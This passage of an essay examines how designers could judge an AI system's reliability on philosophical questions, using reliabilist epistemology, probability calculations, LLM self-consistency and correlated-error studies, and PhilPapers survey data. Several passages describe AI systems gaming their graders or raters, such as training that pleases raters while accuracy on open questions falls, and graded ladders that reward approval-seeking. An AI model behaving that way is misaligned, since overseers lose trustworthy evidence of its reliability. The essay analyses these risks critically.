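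Validation compares a program's output with the world. For example, a hospital can compare a program's forecast of how a disease will progress with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of it. Durán and Formanek regard verification and validation as stronger evidence than expert knowledge, and say that scientists often accept or reject a simulation on the basis of these two methods. Designers can also validate a program's answers to checkable philosophical questions, such as whether an argument is valid, but they cannot do so for open questions, where they most need evidence of reliability.

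Robustness analysis is more promising. Researchers build several models that differ in structure and see whether they give the same result, on the theory that a shared result is unlikely to come from a quirk of one model. In a study that Durán and Formanek describe, two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when infections would peak, although one had 5 to 10 per cent more of the population falling ill. A designer could similarly put a philosophical question to several AI systems. If three systems were each right 60 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions and made their mistakes independently, an answer on which all three agreed would be right about 77 per cent of the time:

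0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.216 / 0.280 ≈ 0.77.

If all three had learned the same mistakes, their agreement would leave the figure at 60 per cent. Systems that learned from much the same books and websites, and from raters with similar opinions, are likely to share many mistakes. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if two systems give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question that has an answer, one of them is wrong.

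Engineers also learn from a method's history. Durán's example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose faulty software gave patients overdoses and which became a lesson in how not to build and test software. Engineers could learn from it because people could tell that the machine had failed. Philosophical methods have histories too, but people usually disagree about whether they succeeded. Nearly everyone now agrees that the old defences of slavery were bad arguments, and a designer could reasonably distrust a method that led to them. She would be relying on a very secure moral judgement, and most open questions have no judgements that secure to learn from.

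Expert knowledge is easy to obtain, since a company can hire philosophers. Durán and Formanek consider it weak evidence on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic, but they give it a larger role in fields such as climate science, where data for validation are scarce. That exception may not extend to philosophy, because climate scientists have at least some measurements they can use to correct one another, while philosophers often have only further arguments.

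Agreement with experts is also easy to mistake for accuracy. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, although Durán notes reports that IBM had exaggerated it. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations came close to what local clinicians thought best. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another. He may be right, but the figures could also mean that doctors in different countries disagree, and then they wouldn't show which doctors were correct. Similarly, a system could learn to predict almost perfectly how philosophers at one university would answer a question. It would be very reliable about what those philosophers think, which can be checked, but a careless tester might report that it was reliable on the question they were answering.

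Another of Durán's indicators is whether an algorithm uses accepted knowledge. He contrasts the face classifier with BenevolentAI, a system that combined medical data with accepted models of genes, diseases and drugs, and identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. A philosophical system could use logic and research on insect nervous systems, which would probably improve it, but philosophy has few accepted theories of its own to add. If a developer used majority opinion among philosophers instead, the system would look less reliable whenever it departed from that opinion, even when it was right.

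The last group of indicators concerns how a community tests and debates an algorithm's output. After BenevolentAI's result, other researchers warned that baricitinib might make some patients more vulnerable to viruses. The team behind the result largely accepted this, and research on the drug continued. Debate may be the most natural indicator for philosophy, because philosophers already judge one another's work this way. It can expose a false premise or an ambiguity that an AI system's developers missed. But the medical researchers could turn to laboratory tests when they disagreed, whereas a philosophical debate about insects may go on indefinitely, and a persuasive system might win it without being right.

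The indicators that remain for open questions therefore depend heavily on philosophical judgement, either directly or through what AI systems have learned from people. They still provide some evidence, since a system that survives criticism from philosophers who disagree with one another is more likely to be reliable than one that nobody has examined. But Durán gives no general rule for weighing the indicators and says that their weight depends on the context, so a designer can't add them up to find out whether her system is right about ethics 60 or 90 per cent of the time.

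### Human-AI teams

People will often use AI to help them reach a view rather than simply accept its answers. Researchers say that a person and an AI system achieve complementarity if they do better together than either does alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, propose to treat it as a further reliability indicator. They define it by comparing errors on a set of cases for which the right answers are known. If *L* is the error of the person, the AI or the team on those cases, the team achieves complementarity when

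*L*(team) < min{*L*(person), *L*(AI)}.

Their version of computational reliabilism concerns third parties, such as a patient whose doctor has consulted an AI system. The patient is justified in accepting the team's conclusion if and only if the way the doctor and the system work together is reliable. Past complementarity is evidence of that reliability, because it suggests that the two correct each other's mistakes. Ferrario and colleagues call the role of complementarity "evidential rather than constitutive". A team can be reliable without it. For example, someone who always deferred to a perfect AI system would be reliable, even though nobody could improve on that system by working with it.

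Complementarity isn't sufficient either. If a person gets 45 answers in a hundred wrong, the AI gets 48 wrong and together they get 42 wrong, they have achieved complementarity but still aren't worth consulting. An overall improvement can also conceal worse results for some groups of cases. Complementarity is also hard to achieve. Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies, in which teams often did better than people alone but on average didn't do better than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. Results were worse for prediction tasks and better for creative ones.

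Philosophers who work with AI may well write better papers, but showing complementarity in this sense requires an answer key. Researchers could measure whether a philosopher with an AI assistant finds more of the invalid steps planted in a set of arguments, but not whether the pair is more often right about insects. Ferrario and colleagues point out that even where answers eventually become available, nobody has them at the time of the decision, so a person must always rely on how the team did in earlier cases. For open questions, nobody has been able to score any earlier cases.

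### The generality problem

Anyone who wants to measure reliability has to decide what to measure it on. The philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this problem against reliabilists in 1998. In one of their examples, a man looks out of his window and believes he sees a maple tree. He has formed this belief by sight, by sight in good light, and by judging a tree from the shape of its leaves. Each of these is a type of process with its own rate of success, and reliabilists have to say which rate determines whether his belief is justified.

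If the type were very broad, such as sight, a belief based on a glimpse across a valley would be as justified as one based on a close look. If it covered only this one occasion, it would be perfectly reliable if the belief were true and perfectly unreliable if it were false, so every true belief would be justified. Conee and Feldman argued that reliabilists need a principled way to choose a type in between and don't have one. Reliabilists have since offered several, but none has won general agreement.

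For AI systems, the difficulty is that a model has no reliability apart from a way of using it and a source of questions. The same model may do better with more time to reason, or with different instructions. Let *f* be a model used in a particular way, and let *D* be a source from which someone draws questions at random. Then

*R*(*f*, *D*) = the probability that *f* correctly answers a question drawn from *D*.

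If *f* or *D* changes, *R* may change too. Statisticians call *D* a distribution because it specifies how often each kind of question comes up.

The face classifier shows how much this can matter. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that it correctly sorts 95 per cent of criminals and 95 per cent of everyone else. About two-fifths of the people in the photographs were convicted or wanted, so about 93 per cent of those it labelled criminals would be criminals. Now suppose the police use it in a town where one person in a hundred is a criminal. For every 10,000 people, it will correctly label 95 of the 100 criminals and wrongly label 495 of the 9,900 others, so only 95 of the 590 people it labels criminals, or about 16 per cent, will be criminals. It still sorts 95 per cent of the town correctly, so someone could truthfully call it 95 per cent reliable, counting all its verdicts, or about 16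 per cent reliable, counting only its accusations.

Designers have an advantage over reliabilist philosophers because they don't need to find the one type of process that determines whether a belief is justified. They can ask what their users will want to know, test the system on a sample of those questions and measure how often it answers correctly. If users have several needs, designers can report a figure for each. For questions whose answers can be checked, this largely turns the generality problem into a problem of good sampling.

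It is harder to tell how reliable a system is on open questions, because a designer can't score the answers. The question whether insects have moral standing, for example, belongs to several classes: it is about ethics, it is about animal minds, and raters may hold strong opinions on it. A system might be right 90 per cent of the time in ethics as a whole but 40 per cent of the time where its raters had strong opinions. If the designer could score the answers, she would discover this and report the lower figure. Instead, she has to judge which class matters from what she knows about how the system works and how her company trained it.

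### Three hundred correct answers

Suppose that a designer gives her system 300 questions about whether arguments are valid, and it gets all of them right. If its true error rate is *p*, and she drew the questions independently and at random, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For an error rate of 1 per cent that comes to

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

A system that was wrong 1 per cent of the time or more would therefore get a perfect score less than 5 per cent of the time. After a perfect score, statisticians would say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. (This differs from a 95 per cent probability that the error rate is that low, which would also depend on what the designer had reason to expect before the test.) Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives the approximate limit, so the designer would need about 3,000 questions without a mistake to bring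 it down to 0.1 per cent.

This is good evidence, and she can get it without a theory of what makes arguments valid, provided that her answer key is right. But it applies only to questions drawn in the same way from the same source. If she took the arguments from logic textbooks, she has limited the error rate only for textbook arguments, while her users may ask about long, untidy newspaper arguments with many unstated premises. Fernández Vargas similarly points out that a person may have a perfect record because he has used an ability only in a narrow range of circumstances, and might easily go wrong in slightly different ones.

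Even for questions from the same source, the limit applies only to the average error rate. If half a per cent of the textbook questions were arguments about probability, the system could get all of them wrong and still have an error rate of only half a per cent. The designer would quite likely have seen one or two such arguments among her 300 questions, but there is about a 22 per cent chance that she would have seen none. Someone who used the system only for arguments about probability would find it useless, even though the designer's claim about its average error rate was true.

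The test sets no upper bound on how often the system might be wrong about the moral standing of insects. A designer may have other reasons to think a system that is good at logic is also good at ethics, but the calculation doesn't include them.

### Pooled scores

Many users will ask a mixture of checkable and open questions. Suppose that 90 per cent of their questions are checkable, and the system gets 98 per cent of these right. The other 10 per cent are open, and it gets 55 per cent of those right. Its overall reliability is

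0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.882 + 0.055 = 0.937,

or 93.7 per cent. That sounds impressive, but if the open questions are yes-or-no questions, the system does little better on them than a coin.

Only someone who already knew the answers to the open questions could calculate the 93.7 per cent. The designer knows the 98 per cent, or has a good estimate of it. If *r* is the system's unknown reliability on open questions, the most she can say is that its overall reliability is

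0.882 + 0.10*r*.

Since *r* could be anything from 0 to 1, the total lies somewhere between 88.2 and 98.2 per cent. The width of this range is the share of questions that are open, so more testing on checkable questions would improve her estimate of the 98 per cent but wouldn't narrow the range. If half the questions were open, the range would run from 49 to 99 per cent, and for a user who asked only open questions, from 0 to 100.

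Requiring the system to be right 90 per cent of the time overall wouldn't protect users either. With the original mixture, a system could meet that requirement with *r* as low as 0.18, which means being wrong about 82 per cent of the open questions. A company that wants its system to be good at philosophy has to set a separate requirement for open questions, and then find evidence that the system meets it.

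The missing figure also affects training. Suppose further training raises the system's score on checkable questions from 98 to 99 per cent, but also makes it more likely to give answers that please its raters, so that its reliability on open questions falls from 55 to 46 per cent. Its overall reliability is then 0.891 + 0.046, or 93.7 per cent, the same as before. The system has become worse at open questions, but the company can see only its improved score on checkable ones.

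## Whether a system can certify its own reliability

An AI company that can't score its system's answers to open questions might ask the system how reliable it is. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to judge a man's honesty by asking him, because an honest man and a liar would both say yes. Most people would agree, but reliabilism seems to allow a very similar procedure.

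### Roxanne's fuel gauge

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel made this objection in 2000 with an example described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge. She knows nothing about its reliability, but she always believes its readings. When the gauge reads full, she concludes that the tank is full, and then infers that the gauge was right this time. She repeats this many times, never records an error, and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

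Each part of this procedure is reliable. Her eyes are good, the gauge works, and she reasons properly from her notes. Reliabilists therefore seem committed to saying that she is justified in her conclusion. Vogel thought it obvious that she wasn't, since she had done nothing to check the gauge, and concluded that reliabilism is false.

Stewart Cohen called the general difficulty the problem of easy knowledge. It affects every theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know it is reliable, including some evidentialist theories. Suppose a table looks red to a man, and he concludes that it is red. He then infers that it isn't a white table under a red light. The inference is valid, but it seems too easy a way to rule out trick lighting. Reliabilists escape the sceptic's circle by denying the priority premise, which also lets Roxanne and this man start their arguments.

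Richard Fumerton objected in 1995 that reliabilists have no grounds for refusing such arguments, because if reliability is enough to justify a belief, it can also justify beliefs about reliability. "You cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception!" he wrote, and he thought that anyone who agreed had a powerful reason to reject externalism.

*Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity*, an article in *Erkenntnis*, separates Fumerton's complaint from Vogel's. To conclude that her gauge is reliable, Roxanne needs memory and inductive reasoning as well as the gauge, whereas a fortune teller named Al needs only his crystal ball, in which he sees the message that crystal balls are reliable. Reliabilists can deny that Al is justified, because crystal balls are unreliable. But his reasoning has the same form as that of someone who uses eyesight to conclude that eyesight is reliable,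 and to Al it seems just as good.

Alston distinguished being justified from showing that one is justified, and he accepted that a person could become justified in trusting perception through a circular argument. He still thought that such an argument offered "a stone instead of bread", because people who ask whether a source is reliable want to tell good sources from bad ones, and a circular argument can support any source whose reliability we assume.

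### Replies to the problem

Some philosophers reject these arguments altogether. Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, argues that they never transmit justification from their premises to their conclusions. Tea-leaf readers and people who trust their gut over the evidence can compile records as spotless as Roxanne's, so a record of this kind is no reason to think that its source is reliable. If Roxanne already had some reason to trust her gauge, that reason supports her conclusion and her notes add nothing. Bondy does not object to track records in general, and Roxanne's notes would be good evidence if she had also measured the fuel in some other way.

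A reliabilist could answer that Bondy is wrong to group Roxanne with the tea-leaf readers, because her method is reading this particular gauge, which works. This reply raises the generality problem again. But someone who doesn't yet know which gauges work is in the same position as the hospital board choosing among ten AI advisers, and has to consider all the faulty gauges that would have given Roxanne the same notes.

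Alston argued that people can't show that perception, memory or reasoning is reliable without relying on it at some point. Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification*, points out that a complete ban on such circular arguments therefore leads to scepticism about whether any of our basic sources is reliable. He also sees a dilemma for anyone who wants to keep these arguments. If it is easy to be justified in believing their premises, crystal-ball gazers can defend their method the same way. If a person first needs evidence that the source is reliable, the argument begs the question. A ban that applies only to machines has much less serious consequences, because people have other sources of information besides a given AI system. A company can refuse to accept the system's output as evidence of its own reliability without becoming sceptical about everything else.

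*Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* makes use of those other sources. It adds a method-coherence condition to reliabilism, so that a belief is justified if and only if

- it comes from a reliable method, and
- that method is sufficiently coherent with the person's other methods.

On the article's first definition, two methods are coherent to the extent that they tend to produce the same beliefs, or beliefs that support each other, about the same times. People reject crystal balls for failing this test. If a gazer predicts that a customer will meet a beautiful stranger this week, and the customer sees and hears no such person, the prediction conflicts with her senses. Roxanne hasn't tested her gauge against anything, so she isn't justified in believing even that the tank is full, and she can't begin her notes. Ordinary drivers do better than Roxanne without trying because, as Bondy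 notes, they see the needle sink as they drive and rise when they fill up.

The condition allows sight and touch to support each other, so it avoids scepticism. Its weakness is that two methods may agree because they share a fault. If a mechanic fitted a second gauge to the same broken sensor, the two gauges would agree perfectly. Neither would be reliable, so Roxanne's beliefs still wouldn't be justified, but she couldn't discover that by comparing the gauges.

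Others accept that a source justifies beliefs only for someone who has evidence of its reliability, and that some of this evidence comes from the source itself, but they see no harm in this. They say that a person must have the justified beliefs and the evidence at the same time, like two playing cards that hold each other up, whereas it would be impossible to have either if each had to come first. When a woman sees a red table, she also remembers that her eyesight has rarely been wrong, and the experience and the memories together justify her belief that the table is red.

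This may be right about eyesight, for which nobody has a fully independent test. But it doesn't help anyone choose between sources, because Al could remember his crystal ball having an equally good record if he had always used the ball to check its own predictions. A circular argument also can't restore trust in a source once someone has a reason to doubt it. If users suspect that training has skewed a system's answers about insects, the company can't reassure them by asking the system.

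### Tests that cannot fail

Michael Titelbaum proposed banning "no-lose investigations", which can't produce evidence against the claim they are meant to test. Roxanne's check of the gauge is an example, because she gets her beliefs about the tank from the gauge, so they will match it whether or not it works.

Probability theory gives a more exact diagnosis. The strength of a test result as evidence of reliability depends on its likelihood ratio:

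P(result | the source is reliable) / P(result | the source is unreliable).

We multiply the odds that the source is reliable before the test by this ratio to get the odds after it. Roxanne is certain to find a match whether or not the gauge works, so her ratio is 1/1 = 1. If she started out 50 per cent confident in the gauge, she should still be 50 per cent confident after a thousand matches. Suppose instead that she fills the tank and watches the needle. If the needle has a 95 per cent chance of rising when the gauge works and a 10 per cent chance when it doesn't, the ratio is 9.5, and seeing it rise should increase her confidence from 50 to about 90 per cent.

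The ratio also explains what is wrong with Al's test. A ban on no-lose investigations would allow the test, because the crystal ball might have shown him that it was unreliable. But if unreliable crystal balls show messages that they are reliable as often as reliable ones would, the ratio is still 1.

A reliabilist could dispute this calculation. If Roxanne knows that the tank is full, her evidence includes that fact as well as the needle's position, and a full tank with the needle at F is more likely if the gauge works. Probability theory can't settle this dispute because it doesn't determine what she knows. But it does show why a designer should ask how often an unreliable system would pass a given test.

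### A model that repeats its answer

Suppose a designer asks a model a yes-or-no question about the moral standing of insects. She then has it work out the answer again from the beginning, and it reaches the same one. Before the test, she thought there was a 0.4 chance that the model was reliable on such questions, a 0.4 chance that its answers were random, and a 0.2 chance that it was consistently biased, so that it usually made the same mistake. A reliable or biased model would repeat its answer with probability 0.9, and a random one with probability 0.5.

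| The model is | Before | Chance of agreement | Before × chance | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reliable | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| random | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| consistently biased | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The products add up to 0.74, and dividing each by 0.74 gives the last column. The designer should now be somewhat more confident that the model is reliable, because its agreement with itself is evidence that it isn't guessing. But she should still think it twice as likely to be reliable as biased, as she did before the test.

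However many times the model repeated its answer, she could never become more than two-thirds confident that it was reliable. If it gave the same answer in five further attempts instead of one, and each had the same chances of agreement, the probability that it was random would fall to about 0.03. The probabilities that it was reliable and biased would be about 0.64 and 0.32.

One question with a known answer would help her more. If a reliable model would get it right nine times in ten and a biased one only once in ten, a correct answer would raise the odds that the model is reliable from 2:1 to 18:1. But she would have to assume that a model biased about insects would also show that bias on the question she could check.

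### Self-evaluation by language models

When a language model repeatedly gives the same answer to a question, developers often treat this as a sign that the answer is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this assumption on difficult multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond and problems from a mathematics competition. Fifty-three people on a graduate computing course asked OpenAI models each of their assigned questions 50 times, producing 265,000 answers. Ding then checked whether the most common answer to a question was more likely to be right when more of the answers agreed.

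Agreement among answers was weak evidence that the most common answer was correct. In 77 per cent of the GPQA results for GPT-4.1, at least 80 per cent of the answers agreed, but the most common answer was still wrong in 48 per cent of those cases, compared with 52 per cent of all its GPQA results. High agreement therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. The ratio was about 1.9 for a smaller version of the model when prompted to reason step by step.

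GPT-4.1 often behaved like the biased model in the designer's example. On 28 per cent of the GPQA questions, it gave highly consistent wrong answers to every person who asked. Some of this consistency was unrelated to the subject, since the models tended to avoid option D even after Ding shuffled the options. The answer key may also have been wrong for a few of the questions.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, but Ding found a similar pattern in a small check on newer Anthropic models. On 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but slightly less accurate. High agreement had a ratio of about 2.3 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus. A developer would need an answer key to find out which kind of model she had.

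A developer can also ask a model whether its answer is correct. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this on questions about medical images. The models tended to accept their own answers more readily than answers from other models, and on average this preference was stronger when their own answers were wrong.

Training can improve self-checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models became much more accurate at judging their own solutions after practising the task, and that the skill extended to solutions from other models. This is good evidence that a model's assessment of its own work can be informative. But the researchers could measure the improvement only because they knew which solutions were correct. Anyone who relied on it for ethical questions would have to assume that it carried over.

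### The escalating ladder

An outside grader might judge a system's reliability better than the system itself can. In a guest post for Forethought arguing for optimism about AI philosophy, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder". Philosophers would grade a system on its philosophical competence, and developers would modify it until it was somewhat better than most philosophers. It would then grade the next system, which would grade the one after it, and so on. The graders would assess the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agreed with the conclusions.

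The plan depends on the premise that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. The author's example is the British philosopher Derek Parfit, whose work is easier to recognise as very good than to match. The author admits that this advantage might run out at some level of competence but would be surprised if it stopped abruptly. A commenter on the post at Forethought found the premise "not at all obvious".

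The premise has some support, since students often recognise a brilliant objection that they would never have thought of. But people who read Parfit today are helped by his reputation and by many years of published criticism, and readers of a new system's arguments would have neither. A reader can also think Parfit's arguments superb and his conclusions false, so recognising good philosophy isn't the same as recognising true answers. The author accepts that the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian might turn out to be equally good philosophers. If so, systems could keep getting better at philosophy without getting any closer to the truth about ethics.

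Dai is more doubtful, because bad philosophy has no flaw as easy for people to spot as a sixth finger in an AI-generated image of a hand. In the comments under *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, he also worries that developers will optimise AI systems for persuasion, and that people won't know how to defend themselves against bad but persuasive arguments.

The ladder could easily create such systems. If developers modify a system until its grader approves of it, the grader will almost certainly approve, whether the system has become better at philosophy or only better at getting that grader's approval. The final grade would be little better as evidence than Roxanne's notes. The developers would need to reserve some graders for the final test, with different weaknesses from the graders used in training.

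Grading by a weaker system has another problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for marking other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it gave them credit for mistakes it had also made. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked them down wherever they were right and it was wrong. This is a problem for a ladder, where each grader must be able to recognise a system better than itself. Graders that read whole arguments may do better than ones that only compare answers, since a good argument might show a grader its own mistake. But *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which model judges favoured models from their own family or models that behaved like them, and a system's successor will often belong to the same family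 and behave similarly.

Small risks also add up. Suppose that each round of grading has a 95 per cent chance of being sound, that failures are independent, and that no later round repairs an earlier failure. The chance that ten rounds are all sound is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Keeping a 95 per cent chance over ten rounds would require each round to be sound about 99.5 per cent of the time. The true figure could be higher than 60 per cent if later graders caught earlier mistakes, or lower if a faulty grader made its successors more likely to fail.

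Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have studied a similar plan, in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this plan could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if no agent were trying to deceive anyone. Much of the work has no clear standard of success, and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Training agents to win human approval would then leave mostly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. This is a prediction, and the paper doesn't measure how often such a chain fails. The worry seems at least as serious for a ladder of philosophers. Physicists could correct their belief in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, with experiments like Michelson and Morley's in 1887, but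 no experiment is likely to expose an early mistake in philosophy.

### Convergence among systems

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests building several different systems and trusting them where they converge, reasoning that systems that find the truth would agree. That may be so, but systems with the same bias would agree too.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) explains that crowds of people can be more accurate than their average member because their errors are partly independent and cancel out. This is why agreement among three independent systems can raise the chance that they are right from 60 to 77 per cent. Now suppose that on half of the questions all three simply repeat an answer from the same books, which is also right 60 per cent of the time. When the systems agree, the chance that they are right is

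(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.216) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.28) = 0.408 / 0.640 ≈ 0.64.

Most of the benefit of consulting three systems has gone, although they still work independently on half of the questions.

Real systems share many mistakes. Kim and colleagues looked at cases where two models had both answered a question wrongly. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas models choosing randomly among the wrong options would have agreed a third of the time. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even independent models would agree more often than random guessers. But models from the same company had more errors in common, which the plausibility of some options doesn't explain. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they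 came from different companies, so a developer who consults the best systems available is less likely to get independent opinions.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but someone without the answer key couldn't have told which model that was.

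*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate how far the models share misconceptions, because the study measured each error as the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is the same for every model. Two people who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. The paper's explanations for the correlations are still plausible: the companies train on much of the same public internet, use similar kinds of human feedback, and build their models in similar ways.

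Consulting several models can still help. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement between different models can select answers better than a model trained to score each step of the reasoning. The benefit depends on how different the models' errors are. Asking one model repeatedly mostly reproduces its errors, and even different models make some of the same ones. Researchers have to measure these shared errors separately for each subject, and in philosophy they can't do so on open questions.

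A designer can make convergence more informative by choosing systems with different biases. Suppose she knows that one company's raters tended to dismiss the interests of insects and another's tended to exaggerate them. If both companies' systems conclude that insects have moral standing, the first system's training pushed it away from that conclusion, so its agreement is better evidence than that of a third system whose raters also exaggerated the interests of insects.

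## Direct evidence of reliability on philosophical questions

A designer who can't rely on AI systems to assess one another's philosophy could compare their answers with those of human philosophers. To learn anything about whether the systems' answers are true, she would need to know how often the philosophers are right, which may not be very often on disputed questions.

### Goldberg's puzzle

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg (2009), in *Reliabilism in Philosophy*, sets out three propositions. Each seems defensible, but they can't all be true:

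1. A belief is justified only if it comes from a reliable process.
2. Goldberg's own beliefs on contested philosophical matters don't come from a reliable process.
3. Some of those beliefs are justified.

Reliabilists are committed to the first proposition. Giving up the third would mean that an intelligent, careful and well-trained person who considers the evidence on both sides still never reaches a justified belief on these matters. "We don't need an evil demon; philosophy itself is the culprit," Goldberg writes, in a passage Lo Guercio quotes in *A puzzle for philosophers*. Lo Guercio's own example is David Lewis, who spent many years answering criticism from the most respected philosophers of his time, so it is hard to see which philosopher is justified if Lewis wasn't.

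Goldberg gives three arguments for the second proposition. If philosophers all use the same method and it leads them to incompatible conclusions, the method can't be producing mostly true beliefs. If they use ordinary reasoning that works well elsewhere, their disagreement suggests that it is unreliable in philosophy. Even a philosopher whose method is reliable has a reason to doubt it when so many others disagree, much as Jones had a reason to doubt his memory when his parents told him he had made it up.

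Lo Guercio replies that philosophers often differ in what he calls their epistemic perspectives. They disagree about what counts as evidence, how much weight to give it, and whether to value, say, coherence above explanatory power. When a philosopher who trusts intuitions about imaginary cases disagrees with one who doesn't, one of them may have a bad method and the other a very reliable one. This is a fair defence of whoever has the reliable method, but it is less useful to a company deciding whose judgement its system should learn from, because the company would have to know which method is reliable.

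Lo Guercio also argues that the second proposition undermines itself. It is a contested philosophical claim, so a philosopher who accepts it has reason to think that her belief in it is unreliable. The proposition could still be true. Thomas Grundmann thinks that scepticism based on disagreement can't escape this problem. In an abstract reproduced in PhilArchive's *Citations of Reliabilism in philosophy*, he describes a more modest version, which holds that most philosophical beliefs are unjustified but exempts beliefs about the most fundamental principles of knowledge. A designer can avoid much of this dispute, because simple arithmetic supports a limited form of Goldberg's claim.

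### A limit set by disagreement

Suppose that a question has several possible answers that exclude one another. At most one of them is true, so only the people who chose that one are right. If *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ are the shares of people who chose each answer, then

average accuracy ≤ max(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ).

If people split 40–35–25 among three answers, we can tell that no more than 40 per cent of them are right, even if we don't know the true answer.

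The best figures on what philosophers think come from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which Bourget and Chalmers (2023) describe in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. They invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. One question was about Newcomb's problem, in which a player may take a closed box alone or take both it and a clear box containing $1,000. A very accurate predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected her to take that box alone, and nothing otherwise. One-boxers point out that people who take only the closed box nearly always leave with a million. Two-boxers reply that the million is already there or it isn't, so taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more than taking one.

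PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports that 38.5 per cent of the 1,071 philosophers who answered favoured two boxes and 30.7 per cent favoured one. The rest were undecided, found the question unclear, or gave another response. An undecided respondent hasn't formed a belief, so it seems fairer to leave these people out, as the last column below does.

| Question | Most popular answer | Share of all who responded | Share of those who chose exactly one listed answer |
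|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two boxes | 38.5% | 55.6% |
| Theory of justification | reliabilism | 28.8% | 40.5% |
| Normative ethics | virtue ethics | 25.0% | 37.8% |

Among philosophers who took a side on Newcomb's problem, 56 per cent are right if two-boxing is correct, and 44 per cent if one-boxing is. Both figures are close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

Philosophers do no better on the question of reliabilism itself. It was the most popular theory of justification, but at most about 40 per cent of those who chose a single theory can be right about justification. When Bourget and Chalmers corrected for respondents' gender and specialisms, coherentism moved ahead of reliabilism, by about 28 per cent to 26.

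The figure for ethics is less secure because the limit applies only to mutually exclusive answers. About 15 per cent of respondents combined two or more of the three theories (deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics), evidently thinking that each could be partly right. If they are correct, someone who chose only virtue ethics has perhaps made a smaller mistake than the table implies.

The limit is also only an upper bound on average accuracy, which could be much lower. About 78 per cent of philosophers accepted that there is an external world and that we can know about it, while about 5 per cent were sceptics. Average accuracy on this question would therefore be about 78 per cent if the majority were right, but about 5 per cent if the sceptics were. Because the limit applies to an average, Lewis may still have been right about nearly everything, but a designer would have to know that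 he was before using him as her standard.

### Are these figures too pessimistic?

Surveys tend to cover disputed questions. Bourget and Chalmers wanted questions that covered many areas of philosophy, worked as multiple choice, and would be familiar to at least half of those invited. A question on which everyone agreed would have taught them little. Physicists would look unreliable too if a survey asked them only how to interpret quantum mechanics. Philosophers are also fairly optimistic about their subject. In the survey, 56 per cent said that there is a lot of philosophical knowledge and only 4 per cent said that there is none, though people's confidence in their own profession isn't strong evidence. These points are a good defence of philosophy as a whole, but they don't help much with the disputed questions, for which a designer has no answer key.

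Specialists might do better than philosophers in general. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online commentary on the survey, reports that 73 per cent of the 48 decision theorists who answered favoured two boxes and 21 per cent favoured one. Their agreement raises the ceiling on reliability to at least 73 per cent. But if one-boxing is correct, the specialists did worse than philosophers in general. The commentary's author believes one-boxing is correct and calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong".

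Specialists may agree because they understand the arguments better, or because people who already hold a view are more likely to take up the subject. The survey offers a possible example of the second. Among 25 philosophers of religion at leading departments, 44 per cent thought that personal identity depends on some further fact beyond the body and psychology, compared with 13 per cent of philosophers at those departments. Many of the specialists probably believed something of the kind before they studied the philosophy of religion. Specialists in normative ethics don't even agree. Of 132 at leading departments, 27 per cent chose only deontology, 20 per cent only consequentialism and 17 per cent only virtue ethics.

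Philosophers have arguably settled some questions. In his guest post for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that they now know logical positivism is false, although serious philosophers once believed it. He also thinks they know that the external world is real and that average utilitarianism, which aims at the highest average welfare, is wrong. If he is right, philosophical reasoning sometimes reaches the truth, and a designer can use the settled questions to test whether a system's reliability on other subjects carries over to philosophy.

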